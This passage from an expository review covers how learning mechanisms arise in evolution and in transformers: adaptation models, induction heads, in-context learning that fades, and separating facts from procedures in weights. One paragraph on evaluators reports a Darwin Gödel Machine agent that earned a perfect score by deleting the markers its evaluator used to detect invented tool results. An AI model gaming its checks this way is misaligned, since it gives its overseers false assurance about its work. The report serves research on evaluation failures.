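The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem. Other systems let agents edit more of the outer loop. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents also make the procedure for modifying an agent editable. A mechanism that was fixed in an earlier system can then vary.

### Lo and Zhao's three kinds of adaptation

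In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model how much faster a population adapts if it can inherit learning or search for improvements. Each member takes one of two actions, and the environment determines which succeeds in each generation. For example, birds could nest on high or low ground, with only the high nests surviving wet years and only the low nests surviving dry ones.

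If a share *p* of years is wet, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share *p* of its birds nests on high ground. If all of them did so, the lineage would die out in the first dry year. For a lineage in which a share *f* nests high, the loss in average log growth is

p × log(p / f) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − f))

Lo and Zhao call this growth regret. In their main example, *p* suddenly rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the behaviour that suits the new conditions, and the others still have *f* = 0.4. The population can then adapt in three ways:

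- **Darwinian.** No lineage changes its behaviour, but the well-adapted lineage gradually outbreeds the other.
- **Lamarckian.** Selection continues, and the poorly adapted lineage also learns. In each generation, its behaviour moves a fraction λ of the remaining distance to the best value, and its offspring inherit the change.
- **Agent-directed.** Before this learning, the poorly adapted lineage also generates one or more variants of its behaviour. Each variant covers a random fraction of the remaining distance, up to a maximum ρ, and an outside evaluator picks the best.

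The table shows the results for λ = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and one variant per generation. The long-run rate measures how quickly growth regret eventually shrinks. Δ, the initial regret of the poorly adapted lineage, is 0.081. *G* is the average contribution of the search.

| Mechanism | Formula for the long-run rate | Rate | Generations until 1% of the regret remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Darwinian** | 2Δ | 0.16 | 145 |
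| **Lamarckian** | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.21 | 22 |
| **Agent-directed** | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G | 0.82 | 6.2 |

The ranking of long-run rates holds if λ > 1 − e^(−Δ), which is 0.078 in this example. The ranking of average times holds under the same condition if the target is strict enough. At λ = 0.05, selection has a higher long-run rate than inherited learning, but the Lamarckian population still reaches the 1 percent target in about 46 generations because it doesn't have to wait for a rare type to spread. At λ = 0.01, it takes 223 generations, longer than selection alone.

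The advantage of agent-directed search over Lamarckian learning comes partly from assuming that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator can always identify the best one. Under these assumptions, the search can only help. Counting generations also leaves out the resources the search uses. Using ten variants instead of one reduces the time only from 6.2 to 3.9 generations. If each variant adds 5 percent of the resources needed for a generation's learning, five variants use the fewest resources overall in this example.

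Despite the paper's title, most of the adaptation process stays fixed. The population's behaviour changes but λ and ρ do not, so the population never gets better at learning or at producing useful variants. The model therefore mainly describes how quickly a population gains suitable content. Lo and Zhao leave it to future research to study improvements that speed up later ones.

They consider an evaluator with the wrong target, where *p* is 0.6 but learning and search both aim for 0.5. The agent-directed lineage approaches 0.5 as quickly as it would have approached 0.6, and more variants only get it there sooner. Its measured performance keeps improving, while its true growth regret settles at about 0.020 instead of zero.

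Natural selection eventually corrects the population, because the lineage with the right behaviour still leaves more descendants. But that lineage's advantage is now only a quarter of what it was against birds that had not changed. Starting from one in 10,000, the lineage would take roughly 450 generations to make up half the population, compared with about 115 under Darwinian evolution.

This correction works because breeding depends on the weather and not on the evaluator. In a program search, the same score often guides the changes and determines which variants survive, so any correction has to come from a separate test. Lo and Zhao describe an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that was supposed to stop inventing results from tools it had not used. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluator used to detect invented results. Pelleriti and colleagues found a less dramatic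 failure when they rescored programs on a contest's hidden tests. On one problem, a search lost 1,610 rating points even though its public score improved, while another system's search gained 1,606.

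## How ordinary training can produce a learning mechanism

A language model trains by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. For each prediction, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. This loss does not measure how well the model would learn something new, so this is object-level training. Yet a trained model can often learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) credits Brown and colleagues with first observing this in-context learning in 2020, in models that nobody had explicitly trained to do it.

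### When it pays to read the context

Suppose a network sees sequences such as "dax 1, blick 0, dax" and has to give the label of the last word. If "dax" has the label 1 in every training sequence, the network can store this association in its weights and ignore the rest of the sequence, which is called in-weights learning. If a coin toss instead decides each word's label afresh in every sequence, a stored label is right only half the time, and a network that ignores the context can't get its average loss below log 2, or about 0.69. The network can get its loss close to zero by finding the earlier "dax" and copying its label.

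The training program is the same in both cases and rewards only correct predictions. The data determine whether the network with the lowest loss remembers or learns from its input. Image benchmarks for meta-learning shuffle the labels between tasks so that a network has to learn them from its input rather than remember them.

Most data are somewhere in between. Suppose a coin toss decides the labels in 30 percent of sequences, and the last word has appeared earlier in 80 percent of all sequences. A network that only remembers labels is right 85 percent of the time. One that only copies the earlier label, and guesses when there is none, is right 90 percent of the time. One that copies when it can and otherwise remembers is right 97 percent of the time, so training can favour both abilities.

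Chan and colleagues (2022) studied which data favour in-context strategies and which favour in-weights strategies. According to Singh and colleagues, in-context learning emerged when there were many classes, the examples of each class varied, and the data were "bursty", meaning that an item that appeared once in a sequence tended to appear there again. When there are many classes, each one is rare, so the network has few chances to memorise it. Bursts put a useful example in the context. Natural text has both properties, since most words are rare and a document about a topic repeats the words for that topic. With other kinds of data, in-weights strategies appeared quickly and in-context learning did not emerge.

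### The induction head

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in its input, and each layer updates these lists. Attention heads move information between them. At each position, a head calculates a query and scores how well every earlier position matches it. The head then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to combine information from the earlier positions.

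Two heads in different layers can form a circuit that copies from context. The second is called an induction head, and researchers often use that name for the whole circuit. Suppose a text mentions someone named Tavi Orlen and, several pages later, the word "Tavi" appears again:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head has added a note to the position of "Orlen" that "Tavi" came just before it.
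2. At the second "Tavi", the induction head in the next layer compares the current token with these notes. The note at "Orlen" matches.
3. The head copies "Orlen" from that position, which makes the model more likely to predict it as the next token.

The circuit can work for a name that never appeared in training. Under the functional test, it is part of a learning mechanism, because it lets the model pick up a new association from one example. It is also learned content, because it would not have formed with different training data.

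### In-context learning that appears and fades

In 2023, Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning could emerge and then disappear if training continued long enough. Their 2025 paper investigates why, using transformers with two attention layers and no other processing blocks. Each training sequence contained two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character to label. The characters came from 12,800 classes, with 20 drawings per class. The third character always belonged to the same class as one of the first two, and each class kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore succeed either by copying the label from the context or by recalling it from training.

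Singh and colleagues used four tests to distinguish the strategies:

| Test | What the network saw | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| **In-context** | The usual characters with new labels, 0 and 1 | Only reading the context could succeed |
| **In-weights** | Neither the right class nor its label in the context | Only memory could succeed |
| **Mixed** | The right label, but next to a character of the wrong class | Memory could succeed, with the context narrowing the choice |
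| **Flipped** | The two usual labels swapped | Whether the network followed the context or its memory |

In-context learning appeared early and then faded. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network had both abilities, but its answers on the flipped test gradually shifted from the context to memory. It never became much better than chance on the in-weights test. By the end of training, it used a mixed strategy, in which it remembered which label went with a character but could give that label only if the label appeared somewhere in the context. It scored 98.7 percent on the mixed test, where guessing would give 50 percent.

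The two strategies had much in common, since in both the second layer attended to the right label and copied it. But the first layer's heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. A label's position then no longer carried information about the character before it, so the second layer matched the new character directly with its remembered label. Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer at earlier stages of training with its final version, and after the initial phase this hardly changed the network's behaviour.

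Singh and colleagues also trained networks on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, as in the coin-toss example, so that only in-context learning could work. These networks got stuck for a long time, but they learned quickly when given a fixed second layer from a network that had ended up relying on memory. In-context learning therefore emerged more easily when memorization worked too, because developing memory helped to build the second layer, which in-context learning could also use.

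But memory also got in the way. If a network had already fully developed the mixed strategy, in-context learning did not emerge even when the data would have allowed it. Singh and colleagues call this combination of cooperation and competition "coopetition". They reproduce it with a small mathematical model whose loss has roughly the form

(context loss + μ) × memory loss + competition

The two strategies share some parameters, and the competition term penalises having both at once. The context strategy is quicker to learn because it has fewer parameters of its own. If both losses start at 1 and μ is 0.1, the product starts at 1.1. Perfecting the context strategy alone reduces the product to 0.1, but only perfecting memory can reduce it to zero. So in-context learning appears first, and memory eventually replaces it.

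If the model was right, in-context learning would last if it worked as well as memory in the long run. Copying was harder than remembering partly because the network had to match two different drawings of a character. When Singh and colleagues made the drawing in the context identical to the one the network had to label, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a larger, 12-layer transformer during the training they ran.

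### Fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same rise and fall without looking at circuits. They trained transformers to predict the colours of balls drawn from urns, to fit linear equations and to classify items. In each case, they drew a fixed set of tasks, such as a certain number of urns, at random from a much wider range and took all the training data from that set.

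They compared the networks with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor is given the training tasks and calculates which one it is probably facing. The generalising predictor is given only the wider range from which those tasks came. For urns with two colours, after *k* red balls in *n* draws, the generalising predictor estimates the chance of red as (k + 1) / (n + 2). Bird A used the same formula to estimate the chance of an attack.

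Suppose there are two training urns of red and blue balls, one with 90 percent red balls and the other with 20 percent. After three red draws, the generalising predictor gives red a chance of 80 percent, while the memorising predictor gives it 89 percent, which is closer to the truth for the first urn. The memorising predictor does badly on a new urn with equal numbers of each colour. After 50 red and 50 blue draws, it assigns almost all probability to the second urn and so gives red a chance of 20 percent, while the generalising predictor gives it 50 percent.

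Wurgaft and colleagues treat the network's answer as a weighted average of the two predictors. The log-odds in favour of memorising are

γ × N^(1 − α) × ΔL − ΔK

where *N* is the amount of training, ΔL is how much worse the generalising predictor does on the training tasks, and ΔK is a penalty for the extra complexity of memorising. They estimate complexity from the size of each predictor's code and data after compression, and raise it to a power β. If the log-odds are 0, the two predictors have equal weight. If they are 2, the memorising predictor has a weight of 88 percent.

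Early in training, *N* is small, so the simpler, generalising predictor dominates. Later, the first term grows and memorising can take over. The log-odds reach zero when

N = (ΔK / (γ × ΔL))^(1 / (1 − α))

If α is 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity penalty makes the switch take four times as long. More training tasks increase the penalty, because there is more to memorise. With enough tasks, the two predictors give nearly the same answers, so ΔL approaches zero and the switch may never happen.

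The formula predicted the networks' outputs very well with only three fitted numbers (α, β and γ) for each set of conditions. The average R², the share of variation it explained, was 0.97 for linear equations, the average agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 for urns. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula represented as a smaller penalty for complexity.

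The good fit shows that the trade-off describes when these networks switch, but not that they calculate anything like it. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that compressed size may be a poor measure of how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement. They also tested the formula on sequences from the training tasks, not on new ones.

### Separate circuits for remembering and generalising

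Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside networks that had learned a similar task. Before training, they randomly generated *K* Markov chains with ten states each, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. They drew every training sequence from one of these chains. The transformer had two layers, each with an attention head and a feedforward block that processes each position separately.

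The network formed a version of the induction head to predict sequences from new chains. This head found all the earlier occurrences of the current state and averaged what had followed them. The network recognised the training chains with a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. This circuit encodes each pair of neighbouring states and averages the codes over the whole sequence. A later block uses the average to retrieve the stored transition probabilities for the chain. When Gibson and colleagues replaced one chain's average with another's, the network made predictions for the second chain.

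The number of training chains determined which circuit the network ended up with:

| Number of chains | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The network memorised the chains and did not form an induction head |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It formed an induction head, but memorisation later replaced it |
| More than about 7,000 | It probably kept the induction head indefinitely |

The first threshold depended on whether the network formed an induction head before it memorised the chains. More chains took longer to memorise, but the induction head took about the same time to form regardless of their number. Near the threshold, 64 networks with different random starts either formed the circuit early or never formed it. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the network the identity of each chain, raised it tenfold.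 Slowing the induction circuit changed neither the data nor what the network could compute, so the complexity of the two solutions can't be the whole explanation.

The second threshold seems to depend on capacity, because a network of this size can't store and retrieve an unlimited number of chains. Gibson and colleagues estimated this threshold by extrapolating from how long memorisation took with fewer chains, so 7,000 is less certain than 94.

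The task recognition head also shows how much the functional test depends on the choice of tasks. It needs less data than the induction head to predict well on chains from training, but it usually does worse on new chains. However, it can learn to generalise rather than memorise, as it did in a simplified version with enough capacity and enough different chains.

### How the circuit gets started

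An induction head needs both its parts to work, so it is not obvious why gradient descent would start to build either one. Gibson and colleagues studied this in a simplified transformer. In randomly generated chains, a sequence is slightly more likely than usual to return to its state from two steps earlier. Attending to the previous state therefore improves predictions a little even without the second part of the circuit. Another weak correlation favours the matching step in the second layer.

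These correlations push training towards an induction head, although the first has little to do with how the finished circuit makes predictions. When Gibson and colleagues removed the first correlation from the data, attention to the previous state at first grew much more slowly, because that attention then depended on the growth of the circuit's second part. This is like the half-wing that was no use for flying but helped an animal to trap insects.

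The conversion of scores into shares explains why the finished circuit can appear suddenly. Suppose one of 100 earlier positions is the right match, and all the others score 0. If the match scores 1, it gets less than 3 percent of the attention. If it scores 5, it gets 60 percent, and if it scores 10, it gets more than 99 percent. The match's score can therefore grow slowly for a long time, with little visible improvement, before the loss drops sharply.

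Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, calculated how stored associations affect this growth. In their two-layer model, three components make up the induction circuit and a fourth stores associations between common tokens. The fourth develops first. Once it is in place, it multiplies the gradient for the induction circuit by

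r + (1 − r) × v

where *r* is the share of queries about rare tokens, which the network can't memorise, and *v* is how often a common token has a different partner from usual. In natural text, for instance, "Alan" might usually come before "Turing" but sometimes before "Baker". If *r* and *v* are both 10 percent, the gradient falls to 19 percent of its former size. If both are zero, it falls to zero, because memory already gives every answer.

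Bursts have the opposite effect. When the context contains many more irrelevant pairs, including the relevant pair twice instead of once doubles the gradient for the induction circuit. These results provide a mechanism for the pattern Chan and colleagues found.

The proofs require simplifications, such as fixing some weights and leaving out the feedforward blocks. The gradient formula is exact only when the vocabulary is very large and the network has fully learned the stored associations. But Musat and colleagues found that a network that could change only these four components learned in much the same way as an unrestricted one.

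Random starting weights also affect which circuit a model learns. In a model with three layers, any two of them can form an induction head, so there are three possible circuits. Musat and colleagues changed two of the starting values and found that different circuits won, often with sharp boundaries between the ranges of values that led to each one. A circuit could win even if its own parts did not start out strongest, because a part it did not use could hold back a competing circuit.

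### Gradient descent inside a transformer

The induction head copies an answer, but some in-context tasks require a calculation. One proposal is that the transformer performs gradient descent on the examples in its input, using its activations in place of weights. Recurrent networks with frozen weights can learn in a similar way.

A small example shows how attention could do this. Suppose the context gives two pairs of numbers, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to find the *y* that goes with x = 3. A learner could use the rule y = wx and start with w = 0. With half the sum of squared errors as its loss and a step size of η, one step of gradient descent gives

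w = η × (the sum of x × y over the examples)

The sum is 1 × 2 + 2 × 4, or 10. With a step size of 0.2, *w* becomes 2 and the prediction is 6. An attention head can get the same result without storing *w*. It multiplies each example's *y* by the product of that example's *x* and the new one, adds the results and scales the total, which gives 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6.

This version uses linear attention, which does not convert attention scores into shares as usual. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Ahn and colleagues that a one-layer transformer of this type, trained to its optimum on such problems, performs one step of gradient descent with a matrix that rescales the gradient. With more layers, it can perform one step per layer. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a similar result for one layer of linear attention.

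In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) extend the idea to ordinary attention, which uses a function called softmax to convert scores into shares. They show that one layer can carry out a step of a related method that gives more weight to examples near the new item. The step is smaller when many examples are close to the new item. When they trained such layers on an artificial classification task, the layers' predictions were similar to those of the method.

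In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, Zhang and Cao (2026) prove that each layer of a transformer with ordinary attention can carry out one step of normalized gradient descent, which controls for the size of the gradient, and that training can produce such a transformer. But they trained a single layer to imitate a step of gradient descent and then applied it repeatedly, so the result does not show that training on text prediction would produce the same mechanism.

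These proofs show what certain transformers can do and, in the simplest cases, what training leads them to do. They don't establish how a large language model learns from its input. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that earlier experiments trained models explicitly for in-context learning, and that the weights in the theoretical constructions had properties unlike those of real models. They compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a language model trained on natural text. The two changed the model's outputs differently when given the same examples, so they called the equivalence an open hypothesis. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) also calls the question debated.

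Similar outputs would not show that two methods are the same. In the example with two pairs of numbers, solving the equation exactly also gives w = 2. *Context Collapse* lists Bayesian inference as another explanation, in which the model infers what kind of source probably produced its input. The task recognition head does something like this.

### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, make a more general claim. They prove that adding context to a transformer's input has exactly the same effect on an output as leaving the context out and changing some weights. The weights are in the feedforward block that comes after attention. If *a* is the attention layer's output without the context, *a′* is its output with the context, and *W* is the block's first weight matrix, the smallest change that works is

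ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

With single numbers instead of lists, this simplifies to W(a′ − a) / a. Suppose W is 4, and the context changes the attention layer's output from 2 to 3. The block then calculates 4 × 3 = 12. Without the context, it would give the same result if W were 6, since 6 × 2 = 12. The context therefore has the same effect as adding 2 to W.

This change describes the effect of the context, but the computer never makes it. The change depends on the item the model is responding to. If another item changed the attention layer's output from 1 to 3, the equivalent change would be 8. In general, no single new set of weights exactly replaces the context, although Dherin and colleagues found a good approximation for a one-layer transformer trained on linear equations.

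The proof covers a much wider range of models than the proofs about gradient descent. It holds for ordinary attention, for recurrent layers and for any weights, including random ones. This breadth limits what the proof shows about learning. Changing an untrained transformer's context changes its output, and by the theorem this is equivalent to a change in its weights, even if the transformer learns nothing useful from the context.

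Dherin and colleagues also write the weight changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this is partly algebra, because one can write any series of additions to the weights this way by choosing a suitable loss for each step. Frank's law has a similar problem, since it has a term for almost any kind of change.

In their experiments with a transformer trained on linear equations, the equivalent changes reduced errors in much the same way as actual gradient descent on the same examples, and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions. As the context grew, the equivalent changes stabilized in networks with attention but not in networks with recurrent layers. These results suggest that training produced useful changes for this kind of problem, which the theorem alone does not show.

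### Selected as a mechanism or kept for its effect on the loss

Gradient descent changes a circuit only through the circuit's effect on the loss. This doesn't rule out selection for learning, because natural selection also favours learning only when it increases fitness in the environment animals face. Whether training selects for learning depends on how the circuit reduces the loss.

In the coin-toss example, an induction head can reduce the loss only by helping the network learn labels it could not have known in advance, so improving predictions is the same as improving learning. Each sequence is effectively a separate task, reading it is the inner loop, and the loss measures how well the network learned from it. Training can reward a learning mechanism in this way without anyone setting up an outer loop.

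In Singh and colleagues' main experiment, where labels stayed the same, the ability to learn new labels faded while training continued to reduce the loss. If training had favoured that ability for its own sake, it would not have replaced it with a strategy that failed on new labels. The circuit behind it lasted only while it helped predict the training data, much as an inherited answer can replace learning when the right answer never changes.

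By Musat and colleagues' formula, when *r* and *v* are both 10 percent, 81 percent of the initial gradient for the induction circuit comes from cases that memory could handle equally well. This part disappears once the network has stored the common associations. The remaining 19 percent comes from cases where memory fails, so from then on only cases that require learning from context strengthen the circuit.

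A circuit may start to form for one reason and persist for another. In Gibson and colleagues' simplified transformer, the first part of the induction head began to grow because of a weak correlation in the data, before the circuit could learn anything from context. The finished circuit persisted only if the data contained too many chains to memorise.

These experiments used small networks and artificial data, so researchers could control how often a network could answer from memory alone. Ordinary text mixes fixed facts, such as the capital of France, with names and definitions that may appear in only one document. Researchers could investigate why an induction head persists in a large language model by changing that mixture during training, or by removing stored facts from the trained weights and checking whether the model still learns from its input.

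## Whether facts and procedures can be separated in trained weights

Facts and procedures that share one set of weights could still be distinct if researchers can remove one without damaging the other, or train one without the other. Several groups have tried this with language models. Most compare facts with procedures such as logic or arithmetic, which isn't quite the distinction between learned content and learning mechanisms. Adding two numbers is a procedure, but it is also a learned skill, and it belongs to the learning mechanism only if it helps the model learn other things.

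### Removing memorised text

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed memorised text from OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They chose what to delete using the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the loss's slope changes as the weights move in a given direction. After training, a small movement in a direction of high curvature usually raises the loss sharply.

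Directions that serve only a few memorised passages rank near the bottom by average curvature. A memorised passage has high curvature in some directions, because a small change can ruin exact recall, but other passages depend on other directions. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage out of 1,000 and 0 for the rest, its average is 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average of 1.

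The edit works as follows:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens. For each weight matrix to be edited, record the numbers that enter it and the gradients at its output.
2. Find the main patterns in the inputs and in the gradients, and the strength of each pattern.
3. Pair every input pattern with every gradient pattern. Each pair picks out one component of the matrix, and the product of the two strengths estimates its curvature.
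4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up 60 percent of the total, and set the others to zero.

For example, if the input patterns have strengths of 3 and 1 and the gradient patterns have strengths of 2 and 1, the four products are 6, 3, 2 and 1. The largest is only half of the total of 12, so the edit keeps the components with products 6 and 3 and deletes the other two.

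Merullo and colleagues edited the feedforward blocks of three layers. The model could then continue only 3.4 percent of a set of memorised training passages word for word, down from 99.9 percent. On famous quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings, the figure fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. A rival method, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which parameters to switch off, left 60 percent of the quotations intact. The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity on other text from 19.0 to 22.8.

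They got a cleaner result with an image classifier trained with random labels on 10 percent of its pictures. Memorising a random label can't help with any other picture. Before the edit, the classifier gave 81.6 percent of the randomly labelled pictures their memorised label and 10.5 percent their correct one. After the edit, those shares were 3.5 and 66.5 percent. Accuracy on new pictures also rose, from 67.0 to 71.7 percent.

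### Which abilities survived

The edited language model kept some abilities much better than others:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit harmed arithmetic more than factual recall, although arithmetic is a procedure. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but gave the sum of 20, 80 and 160 as 220. The model may have memorised many sums, or exact calculation may need directions that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about which explanation is right.

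Some facts also survived the edit. Accuracy hardly changed for common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 percent for companies' chief executives. The edit therefore seems to separate what the model uses often from what it uses rarely, which only partly matches the difference between procedures and facts.

Scores above 100 percent don't necessarily mean the model reasons better. Merullo and colleagues give an example in which the edited model correctly evaluates "False or not (True) and False", which the original got wrong. But the edited model repeats the original's mistake about the first part of the expression, then combines the parts in a way that happens to cancel it.

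The questions with a source text are the closest to in-context learning, because the model can find the answer in its input. The edit did not change the attention heads, including any induction heads, so it isn't very surprising that the model kept this ability. The tests measured accuracy rather than how much data the edited model would need to learn something new. Merullo and colleagues add that memorised text may come back after further training.

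Other attempts to separate the two have been less successful. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes training in which repeated passages could update only one set of components and all other text updated the rest. The model generalised significantly worse than one with standard training, and removing the components reserved for memorisation still damaged it. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models that had memorised wrong answers in reasoning tasks. The circuits that produced correct answers appeared to be subsets of the circuits that produced memorised ones. If so, deleting the parts used only for memorised answers could leave the general ability intact, but deleting the general ability would also destroy the memorised answers.

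### Training a procedure before any facts

Researchers can also try to train a useful procedure into a model before it sees any language. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, first trained transformers on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to its own state and the states of its neighbours. The grids were 12 by 12, each cell had one of ten states, and a small network with random weights served as the rule. The transformer was trained to predict the next block of four cells. Every sequence followed a different rule, so memorising old sequences was little use and the transformer had to work out the rule from the earlier grids.

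After training a model on 164 million tokens of automata data, Lee and colleagues reset the layers that handle input and output tokens, kept the other weights, and trained the whole model on text or code as usual. On one collection of web text, final perplexity was 13.82, versus 14.66 for a model that skipped the first stage. Using the same amount of ordinary text in the first stage gave no improvement, and ten times as much text still did worse than the automata data.

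The largest model had 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 98 billion tokens. It needed about five-eighths as many tokens as a model without the first stage to reach the same perplexity. This comes close to the functional test, with language as the new subject. The effects on reasoning were less consistent. With 32 attempts at each school maths problem, accuracy rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, it rose from 25.9 to 36.5 percent with four attempts but fell slightly, from 15.4 to 15.0 percent, with one.

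To find out which weights carried the benefit, Lee and colleagues reset different parts of the model after the first stage. Resetting the attention weights did the most harm. Keeping the feedforward and normalisation weights made the model worse at web text and had almost no effect on code. After training on the automata, the model also had 22 times as many induction-like heads as an untrained model. This comparison doesn't show how many training on ordinary text would have produced.

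Lee and colleagues conclude that attention learns general ways of inferring rules, whereas feedforward blocks store patterns specific to the data. But the benefit wasn't entirely general. Performance on code improved most after training on automata whose records compressed to 30 to 40 percent of their original size with a standard program, and the code itself compressed to 32 percent. Web text compressed to between 60 and 70 percent, and performance on it improved most after training on less compressible automata. In the first stage, the model seems to have learned roughly how regular its later data would be, which is the kind of information a prior contains. So the experiment separates a learning mechanism from facts about the world, but not from everything the model learned from particular data.

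*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar effect with data generated by formal languages and other simple algorithms. When this data came first and made up 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the total, models reached the same loss with 55 percent of the usual text, 67 percent of the usual code or 86 percent of the usual informal mathematics.

In both cases, the later training on language can still mix facts into the same weights. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving factual values out of the training loss. Memorising a birth date, for example, did not reduce the loss, and the model learned to look it up in a database instead. On standard tests, it performed about as well as much larger models. In a successor, *Co-LMLM* (2026), the model learns when and how to retrieve facts as part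 of the same training. Its weights must still determine which facts a sentence needs, so not all its content can move to the database.

*Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) puts long-term memory in a second trained network instead. These designs are steps towards the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's proposal to keep a model's "cognitive core" without the facts. *HRM-Text* (2026) suggests that a compact model could supply the reasoning in such a system, because its model did well on mathematics without memorising as many facts as usual. The paper does not connect that model to an outside store of facts.

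### Steering between memory and context

In-context learning can fade as a model memorises its training data. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, tried to stop this by making the model forget. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, which can store facts about a word, such as whether it is usually a noun. Their training program reset all the embeddings to random values every 1,000 updates, a technique called active forgetting that they borrowed from earlier work on adapting models to new languages. It kept the other weights, a little as the inherited way of learning survives when one of Grimmer's birds dies.

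Anand and colleagues tested for in-context learning by replacing words with random embeddings and checking whether a model could still infer their part of speech, as a reader can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug" without knowing the word. In a family of published language models, this ability appeared early in training and fell to chance by the end. In a small model with an artificial vocabulary of 10,000 words, active forgetting kept the ability almost perfect, but the model could no longer store useful information in its embeddings.

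Stopping the resets after a while let the model memorise common words and rely on context for rare or unseen ones. A variant of the method also helped GPT-2, an older language model, handle unseen words in a simple logic task. The method works because the embeddings are in a known place and can all be cleared at once, but it does not separate content from mechanism in the rest of the network.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, changed the architecture instead. They also trained ordinary transformers to label handwritten characters and examined how the networks represented each character. Networks that relied on memory grouped the characters by class, while networks that relied on context grouped them by the label given in the context. Few networks used both memory and context well. Chen and colleagues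 attribute this to encoding both kinds of information in a single representation space.

The CoQE design has one encoder that represents each item on its own and another that represents the task described by the context. A label's score is the inner product of the item's vector and the label's vector (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries). Suppose an item's vector is (2, 1), and the stored vectors for labels A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The scores are 2 and 1, so the network outputs A when it uses the stored vectors. If the context contains examples of B, the task encoder replaces B's stored vector with a new one. If the new vector is (1, 1), B's score rises to 3 and the network outputs B.

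CoQE reached 91 percent accuracy when it had to learn labels from context, where guessing would give 50 percent, and 89 percent when it had to remember them. To get these results, Chen and colleagues needed both separate encoders and random noise, which they added during training to the scores that used the context. Without the noise, the network remembered 99.6 percent of labels but scored only 55 percent from context, because the task encoder's vectors became almost the same as the stored ones. Too much noise weakened both abilities.

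The version of weight forgetting that Chen and colleagues tested did worse than an ordinary transformer on these tasks. They point out that it was designed for inputs with random embeddings, which their tasks didn't use. CoQE was tested only on synthetic tasks, and it needs an input that divides neatly into context and question.

### From separability to distinctness

Things that differ only in degree can still be separated, so a successful separation doesn't show that facts and learning mechanisms are different kinds of thing. A teacher can split a class into taller and shorter halves, although height has no natural dividing line. Similarly, if abilities range smoothly from those that use widely shared weights to those that use rarely needed ones, deleting the rarely needed weights will destroy recitation and spare logic. The results of Merullo and colleagues look more like a smooth range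 than two distinct groups, because factual recall and arithmetic fall between recitation and logic.

Removing facts while sparing reasoning is also not enough to show that the two are separate, because recitation might be more fragile, so that any damage would affect it first. The evidence would be stronger if another edit could remove a model's ability to learn from context while leaving its stored facts intact.

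The designs that keep facts in a database or use separate encoders show that engineers can build a system in which content and mechanism are largely separate, as genes and brains are in an animal. They don't show that ordinary training produces the same division.

A failed separation can be just as misleading, because another method might still separate the fact from the mechanism. Suppose a mechanism depends on the number 5 and a fact on the number 2, and a network stores them in two weights as 5 + 2 = 7 and 5 − 2 = 3. Deleting either weight damages both the mechanism and the fact. But subtracting 2 from the first weight and adding 2 to the second makes both weights 5, which removes the fact and leaves the mechanism intact. Deleting one weight at a time would never reveal this. The failure in *Memorization Sinks* may likewise be evidence against that way of dividing up the updates rather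 than against the distinction between facts and mechanisms.

Evidence against the distinction would therefore have to come from many methods, including edits to combinations of weights. It would have to show that the more an edit reduced a model's recall of facts, the more data the model needed to learn unrelated tasks. If this held for every method and for many models, it would be hard to say what "mechanism" referred to in the weights apart from the facts.

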